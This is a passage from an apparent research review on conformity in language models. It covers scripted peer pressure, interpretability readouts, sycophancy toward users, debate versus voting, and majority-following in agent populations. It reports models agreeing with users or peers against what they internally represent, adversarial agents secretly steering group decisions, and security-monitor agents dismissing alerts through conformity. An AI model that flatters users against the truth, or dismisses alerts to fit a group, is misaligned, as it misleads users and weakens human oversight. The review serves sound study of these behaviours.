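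The jump from 8 to 89 percent shows that Qwen3.5 4B's resistance depended heavily on seeing its own first answer. Written commitment had a similar effect on Deutsch and Gerard's students. Copying could also explain the result, because the first answer gives the model another complete sentence to repeat. Neither explanation fits Llama, which yielded less often when its answer was hidden.

### Adding the bridge to the model's activations

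Ni and Zou tested whether a representation of the original bridge influences the answer by strengthening its pattern in the residual streams of models that had given in. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely next word in 41 percent of cases for Qwen3.5 4B and 19 percent for Qwen3.6 27B. Strengthening an unrelated bridge had this effect in 8 and 9 percent of cases, respectively. In Gemma the original bridge did no better than an unrelated one, and in Llama it never restored the answer. Adding the pattern for the original answer itself worked in all four models, in 66 to 98 percent of cases.

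The researchers picked the best intervention strength after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6 27B the margins of error for the two bridges meet. The clearer result, for Qwen3.5 4B, shows only that the model can still get from "Spain" to "Madrid" when it receives a stronger signal for "Spain", not what the weaker signal was doing before. The failure in Gemma is also inconclusive, since the model may use the bridge in a way that this intervention does not affect.

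Ni and Zou registered their main hypotheses and measures before collecting the test data, and they report several failures. They predicted that models would represent the bridge more strongly if they had already answered, but this held only for Gemma. A planned test with people as bridges failed its preliminary checks, so they never ran it. They also had copies of each model debate, and counted the answers they could read from the residual stream instead of the stated ones. In the first round after the copies saw one another's answers, this was less accurate than counting the stated answers for all four models.

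Ni and Zou also changed the layer-selection rules from one model to the next. For Qwen3.6 27B, the original rule selected a single layer near the output, where the two lenses read the bridge equally well. The replacement rule relaxed a validation check that the model would otherwise have failed, by 0.28 to 0.30. They recorded these changes before the test runs, but the changes make the readouts harder to compare across models.

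### Why a retained premise is not a belief

Someone who accepts that the answer is Rome could think that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy or that Rome is the capital of Spain. The second error leaves "Spain" in place, so finding that bridge in a model's internal representations doesn't rule out that the model has accepted the group's answer. A model may also represent "Spain" simply because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, even as it defers to the group.

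The Jacobian lens can also find words that have no influence on what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages and found "Spanish" in its middle layers during several tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that probes, small classifiers trained to detect information in a model's activations, may also accurately detect information that the model never uses.

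A near-zero readout also proves little. In another check, a coordinator required the model to state a particular wrong answer whatever it believed, and the model almost always obeyed. The readout was then only 0.25 for Qwen3.5 4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the others, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when the models answered alone. A model that has been told what to say does not need to work out the correct answer. Llama's readout of 0.03 after yielding is therefore poor evidence that its peers had persuaded it, especially since the readout rose to 0.25 when its earlier answer was hidden.

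This check also complicates Ni and Zou's conclusion that the two Qwen models' yielding looks like public compliance without private acceptance. The models were certainly only complying when they followed the coordinator, yet the bridge was weak or missing. A strong bridge is therefore not a general sign of compliance. It may instead mean that the model was still working on the question when it gave in, which a model weighing its peers' answers would also do.

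A more direct test would look for signs that the model regards the group's answer as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to look for internal scepticism while a model repeats a claim. An ordinary model represented false claims in its prompt as false, while a model trained to accept claims in a special section of the prompt treated them much like true ones. Using the lens in this way while a model repeats its peers' answer would give better evidence of whether it accepts that answer than the name of a country does.

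### Where the peers' influence enters

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) located the layers at which peers change a model's answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, with more than 80 percent confidence, when it was alone. Three other models then argued for the same wrong option, and a closing line stated that all three agreed. Llama switched to a wrong answer on 76 percent of the questions.

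The researchers ran each question with and without the peers. They then used activation patching, copying the residual stream from the run without peers into the run with peers, one layer at a time. Patching at layer 12 or earlier had no effect. The right answer began to recover at layer 14, and patching at any layer from 18 onwards undid about 97 percent of the peers' effect.

The recovery in the later layers is unsurprising, because replacing the stream just before the output amounts to replacing the answer. The useful finding is that the peers' text affects the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that this happens through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from other words in the prompt. Any text influences a later answer this way, whether it contains a group's expectations, evidence or just a letter to copy.

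The researchers also looked for a mechanism dedicated to yielding. They split the residual stream into more interpretable features, then restored the usual values of the features that the peers had changed most. This lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 22 percentage points. Resetting only the features that had weakened lowered it by about 16 points, while resetting only those that had strengthened had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that peer pressure mainly suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning rather than activating a special circuit for agreement. However, the probability of the right answer rose by only 3.5 points, so the reset did not restore the model's original knowledge.

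Two of their other results are evidence against a wish to please peers as the main cause. In 10 of 12 comparisons across four model families, base models yielded at least as often as their post-trained versions. On 98 percent of questions, Llama yielded more when the same arguments appeared as its own earlier messages than when they appeared as messages from peers. Agreeing with its own messages would not win its peers' approval, though the model might be trying to stay consistent.

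### Models that agree with a user

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, disagrees about whether models still represent the right answer internally when they yield. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, told seven models that the user believed a wrong option was right, and the models agreed 64 percent of the time on average. Using the logit lens, they found that Llama 3.1 8B began to favour the user's option at about layer 19. The correct option never gained a strong lead in the earlier layers, although it did when the user gave no opinion. The model therefore seems never to settle on the right answer, rather than reaching it and then hiding it. But Ni and Zou's failed attempt to read answer letters shows that such readings can miss an answer the model would have given alone.

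In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) in 12 models that responded differently to true and false statements. Many of these heads also distinguished a user's correct opinions from incorrect ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B made it agree with wrong opinions 81 percent of the time, up from 28 percent, but barely changed its accuracy in judging isolated statements (69 to 70 percent). The heads therefore seem to help the model disagree with a mistaken user.

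*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) objects that Pandey found these heads by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, so the heads probably track truth rather than agreement. A truth signal would still be relevant, because compliance without acceptance requires the model to represent the error while agreeing. A bigger problem is that Pandey averaged the signal over prompts regardless of the model's response. Gemma 2 2B agreed with only 28 percent of the wrong opinions, so much of its "this is wrong" signal may come from cases where it did not agree. Pandey uses "lying" only for a pattern in the activations and does not claim that the models intend to deceive.

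### Compliance without a social motive

Clear evidence that a model states an answer it does not accept would not show why it does so. The model could have a motive similar to wanting to belong, which may lead a person to say "Rome" while still thinking "Madrid". But a model writing a scene about such a person would also need both answers, one for what the character says and one for what the character knows. Three of Ni and Zou's models could really be writing such a scene, because the prompt introduces a transcript of AI agents and asks the model to continue it.

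Behavioural experiments with assigned beliefs have the same ambiguity. Yashwanth YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, gave agents private opinions that conflicted with a group's norm and found that most conformed in public. Three models did so more than 83 percent of the time even without an instruction to fit in or a statement that others seemed to support the norm. But the private opinion was still a line in the prompt, so an agent that hid it could have been seeking acceptance or playing a character who seeks it.

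Models can also represent one answer internally and give another when they copy examples that come from no group and express no expectations. Pandey describes an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which models saw a series of examples with false labels and then had to label a new one. The middle layers computed the correct label before later layers copied the false one.

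## Majority influence when models debate one another

In multi-agent debate, models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, whereas scripted peers repeat the same answer regardless of the model's response. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a widely copied version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) to make answers more accurate. Debates also show how a majority influences a model when the majority's members can be right, give reasons and change their answers.

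### How a debate runs

Each agent first answers alone. In every later round, the software gives each agent the question and the previous round's answers, usually with the reasoning behind them, and prompts it for an updated answer. The agents all update at the same time. After the last round, the software returns the most common answer.

Suppose three agents debate a question whose right answer is A. One says A and two say B, so an immediate vote would give B. In the next round, the lone agent reads two Bs, and each of the others reads one A and one B. If the agents exchange only letters and are equally reliable and independent, then under the benchmark for sensible yielding all three should choose B, which is the same wrong answer the vote would have given.

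Real agents are less predictable. Suppose the lone agent keeps its answer half the time and each of the other two switches to A 20 percent of the time. The next vote is then right in 20 percent of these cases. If wrong answers are just as persuasive, a lone wrong agent will overturn a right pair equally often. Of 100 split questions, 70 might start with a right pair and 30 with a lone right agent. Discussion would then correct 6 wrong votes and overturn 14 right ones. It improves the vote only if right answers persuade more often than wrong ones, by enough to offset the larger number of right majorities.

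*Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* describes a 2023 debate in which an agent started with the right answer but abandoned it after reading the explanations of two mistaken peers.

Live peers make mistakes at their natural rate, so researchers can measure how often the same group corrects its members and how often it misleads them. Unlike scripted peers, live peers also influence one another. But researchers can't control what they write. A large majority is more likely on an easy question, and a peer with the right answer may also give better reasons, so the majority's size, accuracy and quality of argument vary together.

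### How much of the gain comes from voting

When a debate beats a single agent, the cause could be the use of several agents or the discussion between them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated these two effects by counting the agents' answers before any discussion. They ran five copies of a model on seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives accuracy in percent for debates in which every agent reads all the others' answers.

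| Model and test | One agent | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, average | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 62.0 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 73.2 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 89.0 |

On average, the plain vote beat every form of debate tested. For Qwen, this result depends on the arithmetic test. Over the other six tests, two rounds of debate scored 73.4 percent and the vote 73.2 percent. Debate also did slightly better on some tests, such as common sense (85.7 against 83.0 percent for Qwen). The results therefore better support the claim that voting provides most of the gain than the claim that debate is always worse.

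Choi, Zhu and Li also argue formally that discussion does not raise expected accuracy. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each option. If the number for the right answer is *α* and the total is *A*, the agent answers correctly with probability *p* = *α*/*A*. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an option's number for every agent that chose that option, including itself. If it counts *n* answers, of which *c* are right, its probability of answering correctly becomes (*α* + *c*)/(*A* + *n*). If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of *c* is *np*. The expected new probability is then (*Ap* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*), which equals *p*. This makes *p* a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

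For example, five agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. If all five answer correctly, everyone's probability of being right rises to 80 percent. If only one does, it falls to 40 percent. The agents become more alike, but whether they become more or less accurate depends on luck in the first round. After one round of discussion, the accuracy of the vote falls slightly, from 68.3 to 66.7 percent, because the agents no longer err independently. Voting corrects scattered errors, but once the agents all agree, the vote is only as accurate as each of them. The same loss of independence may explain part of Qwen's fall in arithmetic.

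The theorem rests on the strong assumptions that every answer adds the same amount to a belief, whether it is right or wrong, and that reasons have no effect of their own. Because it describes agents that only count answers, it cannot show that argument is useless. Choi, Zhu and Li found that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy would also stay flat if good and bad arguments cancelled each other out.

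Making the agents more conformist helped because the majority was usually right. When each agent adopted the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time, Qwen's average after two rounds rose from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, close to the result of a plain vote.

### When discussion can overturn a wrong majority

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, replace the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive with a model in which each agent has a private answer and a public one. When the majority it sees contradicts its private answer, an agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, and if it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. Otherwise it states its own answer and reconsiders with a probability that grows with the share of peers who disagree. An agent that reconsiders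 reaches the right answer with probability *r*.

If *ρ* is the agents' readiness to reconsider, the net rate of correction is *γ* = *ρ*(2*r* − 1). When almost the whole group is wrong, the small share of agents who are privately right is multiplied each round by 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*, so it grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, *γ* is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.55, so the right minority spreads if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55 percent of the time. If *r* is one half, *γ* is zero and the minority cannot grow. The model can therefore contradict Choi, Zhu and Li's only because in it reconsideration can favour the truth.

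Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on problems that agents can solve by pooling private clues. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less discussion improved on voting. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the improvement. Forcing them never to state it increased the improvement only for GPT-4o-mini. These problems favour discussion because a vote cannot use clues that most voters have not seen.

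Mansuri and colleagues measured private answers with a separate query that told the agent nobody would see its reply. They counted an agent as withholding dissent when its earlier private answer differed from the majority's but it now publicly stated the majority's answer. This definition also includes agents whose peers had just convinced them. Only cases in which the private answer stayed the same look like public compliance, and the researchers do not claim that the private answer is what a model believes.

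Discussion also beat the initial vote in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which used logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents debate one character at a time to work out who is who. After debate, groups solved 69.3 percent of four-character puzzles, up from 17.3 percent in the initial vote, and 36.0 percent of eight-character puzzles, up from 3.3 percent. GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote, which may have helped, but individual agents also improved, from 35.3 to 77.1 percent on the four-character puzzles.

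Before the debate, the group's vote was thus right less often than its average member. This can happen when one strong agent solves a puzzle and two weaker ones outvote it, and most of the teams combined models of different strength. Discussion gives the strong agent a chance to persuade the others, but Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that adding a weaker model to a debate with a stronger one could make the result worse than it would have been without discussion.

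Wu and colleagues also tracked agents that started a round in an incorrect majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weak model, ended with the correct answer in 3.6 percent of these cases in one team. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 30.0 and 34.4 percent of cases. Agents in a correct majority kept their answer more than 97 percent of the time.

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) cites the 3.6 percent figure as a sign that weak models in general abandon correct judgments to conform. But the agents behind this figure began with the wrong answer, so they had no correct judgment to abandon. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rate to pressure from the majority. An agent may find an error harder to give up when a peer shares it, but it may also be unable to solve the puzzle. Comparing these agents with others that made the same error and reconsidered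 it alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### How many changes of answer need peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions alone. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. It reconsidered without seeing its peers' responses, saw only their answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning.

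The agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers with no peers at all, 46.9 percent after seeing the peers' answers and 50.6 percent after seeing the reasoning too. Hao and colleagues sort the pairs by the least influence that produced a change:

| Behaviour of the agent | Pairs | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes without peers | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Otherwise stable, but adopts a peer's answer after seeing answers alone | 960 | 18.5 |
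| Adopts a peer's answer only after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Never changes | 1,687 | 32.4 |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8 |

The 960 cases that the researchers call strict conformity make up 29.3 percent of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. They also make up 39.4 percent of all the changes made after the agent saw its peers' answers.

This is a better estimate than the raw count, but one run without peers does not prove that an agent's answer is stable. On another set of questions, identical first-round prompts gave different answers in 22.4 percent of comparisons, even at temperature 0. Some of the 960 agents might have changed without peers in a second run, and some of the 1,923 might have followed their peers if their answers had been more stable. The rate of change without peers also varies by model, from 11.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash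 to 74.1 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

Strict conformity corrected errors more often than it introduced them. Of the 960 cases, the agent corrected an error in 349, gave up a right answer in 295, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 316. In 49.2 percent of the stable pairs that started wrong, no peer had the right answer, so the agent could not have benefited from conforming. Where a peer did have it, agents adopted a correction 33.1 percent of the time and an error 24.4 percent of the time, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. Agents were thus somewhat more responsive to right answers, an asymmetry that Choi, Zhu and Li's theorem leaves out.

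Full debate, in which agents read one another's reasoning, improved the group's decisions no more than having each agent reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the group's vote was right 76.2 percent of the time at first and 77.4 percent after either process. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong and used 57 percent more text.

Hao and colleagues compare the step from peers' answers to peers' reasoning with Deutsch and Gerard's distinction between normative and informational influence. The parallel is loose, because a peer's answer is also evidence even without the reasoning.

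### Numbers, arguments and abler speakers

An agent might follow a group because more members favour an answer, because their arguments are convincing, or because it thinks they are more competent. Researchers need a different test for each of these influences.

The number of peers who give an answer affects an agent even when researchers choose which answers it sees. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers and varied how many answered correctly. Its accuracy was 5.6 percent with no correct peers, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three.

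Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. A representative agent read the opinions of five peers once and made the final decision. The researchers secretly told some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three, and Gemma 3 12B's fell below 10 percent with five. Each adversary replaced an honest peer, so three adversaries turned a majority that was usually right into a wrong one, and a representative that simply counted opinions would also fail at that point.

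*Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) reports that lone dissenters in group discussions were the most likely to switch to the group's opinion. A second dissenter reduced conformity only a little, whereas one ally removes most conformity in people. The agent that opened the discussion had an outsized influence on the outcome, so the number of agents on each side does not fully explain it.

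In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contested topics, such as basic income and the death penalty. Debaters argued for or against a proposal over three turns. After each turn, a neutral GPT-4o agent picked the most persuasive debater, and the researchers counted this as conformity to that debater's side. With this measure, an advantage in numbers can easily look like conformity, because a side with more debaters has more chances to be picked. The researchers used model size as a stand-in for intelligence and concluded that neutral agents conform both to majorities and to more intelligent debaters.

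But if the neutral agent picked a speaker at random, a side with two of the three debaters would win two thirds of the turns. The table compares the results with that baseline, averaging over debates in which the side argued for the proposal and debates in which it argued against.

| Side | Opponents | Turns won (percent) | Random choice of speaker (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | One debater, same model | 63.5 | 66.7 |
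| One larger model | One smaller model | 67.3 | 50.0 |
| One larger model | Two smaller models | 62.1 | 33.3 |
| Two larger models | One smaller model | 78.8 | 66.7 |

When the debaters were equally capable, the majority won no more often than chance would predict, so these results are not evidence that the neutral agent favored the larger side for its size. The tests with majorities of four and eight don't settle this either, because adding debaters to a side also makes it more likely to win by chance. Model size did have an effect, since one larger model beat two smaller ones almost twice as often as random choice would predict. However, the questions have no right answer, and choosing the best speaker is not the same as changing one's mind.

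The advantage of larger models is not evidence that other models defer to their status, since larger models may, as Choi, Kim and colleagues suggest, present more logical and persuasive arguments. Ko and colleagues varied what they call perceived expertise by changing the size of the adversaries' model, not by giving the adversaries titles. Qwen2.5 14B misled a representative more than Qwen2.5 7B did, which either deference or better arguments could explain. On several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B also misled Qwen representatives more than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is more capable. The researchers suggest that a familiar style makes an argument more persuasive. To isolate deference, an experiment would have to present the same message under different titles, as some of the experiments with scripted peers did.

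The length of an argument may also affect its influence. In people, those who speak most often gain the most influence, an effect psychologists call the dominant speaker effect. Ko and colleagues lengthened a single adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On a test of social bias, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the text contained enough information to answer the question, but hardly changed when it did not. Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the effect may come from their content as well as their length.

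The adversaries' persuasive style had no consistent effect. Three adversaries swayed Qwen2.5 7B no more when they appealed to credibility, logic or emotion than when they didn't. The same appeals lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to 7 points on the ambiguous bias questions but had no effect on the clear ones.

Hao and colleagues came closer to isolating the argument itself. A single peer gave the same wrong answer in four forms, and the researchers measured how often a model adopted it, in percent:

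| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer with a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer with generic text that solves nothing | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer with plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

All three models followed specific reasoning more often than generic text. GPT-4o was also swayed by text that only looked like reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash became more resistant to it. The specific arguments were about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of their effect. The researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary debates.

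### When the minority is right

He and colleagues measured how often a final vote overrules a correct agent. Three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and debated each for two rounds. They still split two to one on 686 questions after the debate, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5 percent). The vote was right on 74.3 percent of all questions. A judge that sided with the lone agent whenever it was right, and with the majority otherwise, would have reached 84.3 percent.

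Always siding with the minority would make the results worse, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise when the minority is right. It uses features such as whether the lone agent kept its position throughout, whether it brought new evidence and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. When the classifier overturned a majority, it was right 81.2 percent of the time. This figure may be optimistic because the researchers set the classifier's threshold separately for each test to maximise the net gain. Asking a language model to read the debate and pick the winner did more harm than good, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes as the debaters.

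In all 175 cases the correct agent held out, so these cases do not measure conformity. If it had given in, the debate would have ended in unanimous error and would not have been counted. To find debates in which the correct agent gave in, researchers would have to compare the agents' final answers with the ones they gave before the debate.

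## Consensus in large populations of agents

Multi-agent debates usually involve a few agents and a question with a right answer. Some researchers instead simulate dozens or hundreds of agents and give them a question with no right answer. Each agent sees only what the others have chosen, not their arguments, so persuasion cannot explain any consensus they reach.

### Choosing between two letters

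De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia reported an experiment of this kind in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, published in Science Advances in August 2026. They had released it as a preprint in 2024 under the title *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

At the start, half the agents support the letter k and half support z. At each step, the software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current letters, and asks which letter it wants to support. The agents have no memory and do not see their own current letter. They get no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree, although the prompt calls the others "your friends".

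The software also swaps the two letters at random between steps to cancel out any preference for one of them. This did not work with meaningful words. The models' bias toward "yes" over "no" was so strong that they did not always follow even a unanimous group.

With 50 agents and an average of ten updates each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards agreement but had not reached it when the runs ended.

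### The majority force

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how an agent's choice depends on the state of the group. They write *m* for the lead of the first option, which is the number of its supporters minus the number of its opponents, divided by the size of the group. A 60 to 40 split gives *m* = 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

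*P* = ½(1 + tanh(*βm*))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which they call the majority force, sets how steep the curve is. At *β* = 0 the agent picks at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority. The formula fitted every model in the preprint except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against the majority when the lead was small. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert later found similar S-shaped curves in single agents facing scripted peers.

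On average, a small lead grows if *β* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40. If *β* is 0.8, an agent joins the majority with a probability of about 58 percent. This is less than the 60 percent who already support it, so the group drifts back to an even split. If *β* is 1.5, the probability is about 65 percent, so the lead grows until the probability of joining the majority equals the majority's share of the group. A large group settles at about 93 to 7.

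A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but not necessarily a consensus. Even when all the others agree, an agent with *β* = 1.5 picks the opposite option about 5 percent of the time. In a group of 50, that produces two or three new dissenters per round, with each agent updating once a round. If *β* is 3, the rate is about 0.25 percent, and a unanimous group of 50 would typically go several rounds without a dissenter.

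### How large a group can agree

An agent in a unanimous group dissents with a probability of roughly e^(−2*β*), so *N* agents produce about *N* · e^(−2*β*) dissenters per round. This number falls below one when *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for full agreement. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with group size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold would in practice never agree.

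The majority force also weakened in most models as the list of agents grew longer. Each model therefore has a critical group size, at which its falling force meets the rising threshold. ScienceAlert gives these estimates from the published study, and the last column follows from the formula for the threshold:

| Model | Critical group size | Majority force needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | 1.7 |
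| GPT-4o | About 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not reached at 1,000 | Above 3.5 |

In one simulation of 150 Llama agents, any group that failed to agree had to split in two. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to be stable, and one group of 25 agreed quickly.

All the models in the preprint date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, so these limits are weak evidence about the agents in use when the article appeared. Newer models may not show the same decline in majority force. In later tests by the same researchers on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the force stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. Group size would still have a limit, because the threshold keeps rising, but a constant force of 3 would be enough for about 400 agents and a force of 4 for about 3,000.

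De Marzo and colleagues report that the critical size grows exponentially with a model's score on a general knowledge test. This would follow if the majority force rises steadily with the test score, because the critical size is itself an exponential function of that force.

They also compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because Dunbar's number concerns relationships that people have to keep up, whereas the agents only read a list of strangers' letters.

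Agreement is harder when agents choose among many values. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had agents exchange messages to settle on a single number, with no reason to prefer any one. The groups did not reliably agree even when every agent was honest, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions. Agents who all start with different numbers have no majority to follow, whereas any imbalance between two letters creates one.

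### Groups that settle on the less preferred option

Few real choices are as neutral as k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "gun control" against "gun rights" to "cats" against "dogs". They added a bias *h* to the formula:

*P* = ½(1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)))

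A bias of 0.2 towards the first option means that an agent is undecided when the second option leads by 60 to 40.

If the majority force is above 1 and the bias is small enough, a group can remain on either side. The largest bias that permits this is

*h*꜀ = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) · artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2, the limit is about 0.27. Suppose agents with this majority force have a bias of 0.2. In an evenly split group, each chooses the first option 69 percent of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will come to favour it. But if a large group starts with 95 percent for the second option, it settles at about 94 to 6 for that option and stays there for a very long time. With a bias of 0.3, it would return to the first option.

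Gemma 3 27B behaved like this when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly split ended up favouring self-identification, but almost all groups that started 90 to 10 in favour of biological sex classification ended up favouring that instead. Gemma always returned to renewables when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. Over 60 percent of Gemma's opinion pairs fell in the range where both outcomes are stable, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. Changing the wording of the prompt moved some pairs in or out of this range.

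De Marzo and colleagues call such a group collectively misaligned, meaning only that it has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. By that definition, a group that prefers dogs and settles on cats is misaligned. The result shows that a group's history can outweigh its members' preferences, which would be a safety problem if one of the options were harmful. The experiment did not test whether models give up a refusal or carry out a harmful act.

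It also does not show that agents abandon a conviction, because each update is a new query to a model with no memory of earlier ones. The group's past affects an update only through the list of current opinions.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, also found that interaction can magnify or overturn individual agents' biases, and that the effect depends nonlinearly on group size.

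### Committed minorities

If a group can settle on either of two positions, temporary pressure might move it from one to the other. De Marzo and colleagues tested this by adding stubborn agents that never change their opinion and later removing them. In the gender example, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones moved the group to the other position, and it stayed there after the stubborn agents were removed. In the energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

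Thirty-five agents are 41 percent of the enlarged group, but De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent can be enough in some cases. Their equations suggest that the number needed depends on which option the stubborn agents support. With *β* = 2 and a bias of 0.2, for example, it takes about 40 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones to push the group away from the option it prefers, but only about 4 per 100 to push it back.

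Groups of people also have tipping points. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment by Centola and colleagues in which 194 people in ten groups first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added computer-controlled players who insisted on another name. Few people switched in groups where these players made up less than 25 percent, but 72 percent switched in the other groups.

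*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found no lasting shift of this kind. Its 12 agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, act as security monitors who either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. They meet in random pairs, choose without seeing each other's current decision, and remember their last five encounters. The prompt offers a reward for matching the partner, so yielding is an instruction here, and the experiment measures only which option prevails.

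Magistrali and Shani first recorded how often honest agents dismissed a borderline alert when they remembered zero to five dismissals by partners. They used these records to predict how often honest agents would dismiss the alert if some other agents always did. For example, if four of the 12 agents always dismiss and the honest agents dismiss 65 percent of the time, about 77 percent of the group's decisions are dismissals. From that percentage, one can calculate how many dismissals an agent is likely to remember, and then use the records to estimate how often an honest agent would dismiss. The predicted rate is the one for which this calculation returns the same rate it started with.

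They recorded their predictions before the attacks, and these were accurate to within one percentage point:

| Committed agents (of 12) | Predicted dismissals by honest agents (percent) | Observed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 68.5 |

When Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with honest ones after 5 or 30 rounds, the group's average returned close to its original level. But in all four runs where they waited for a sustained majority for dismissal and then removed the committed agents without replacing them, a majority for dismissal later reappeared for a time.

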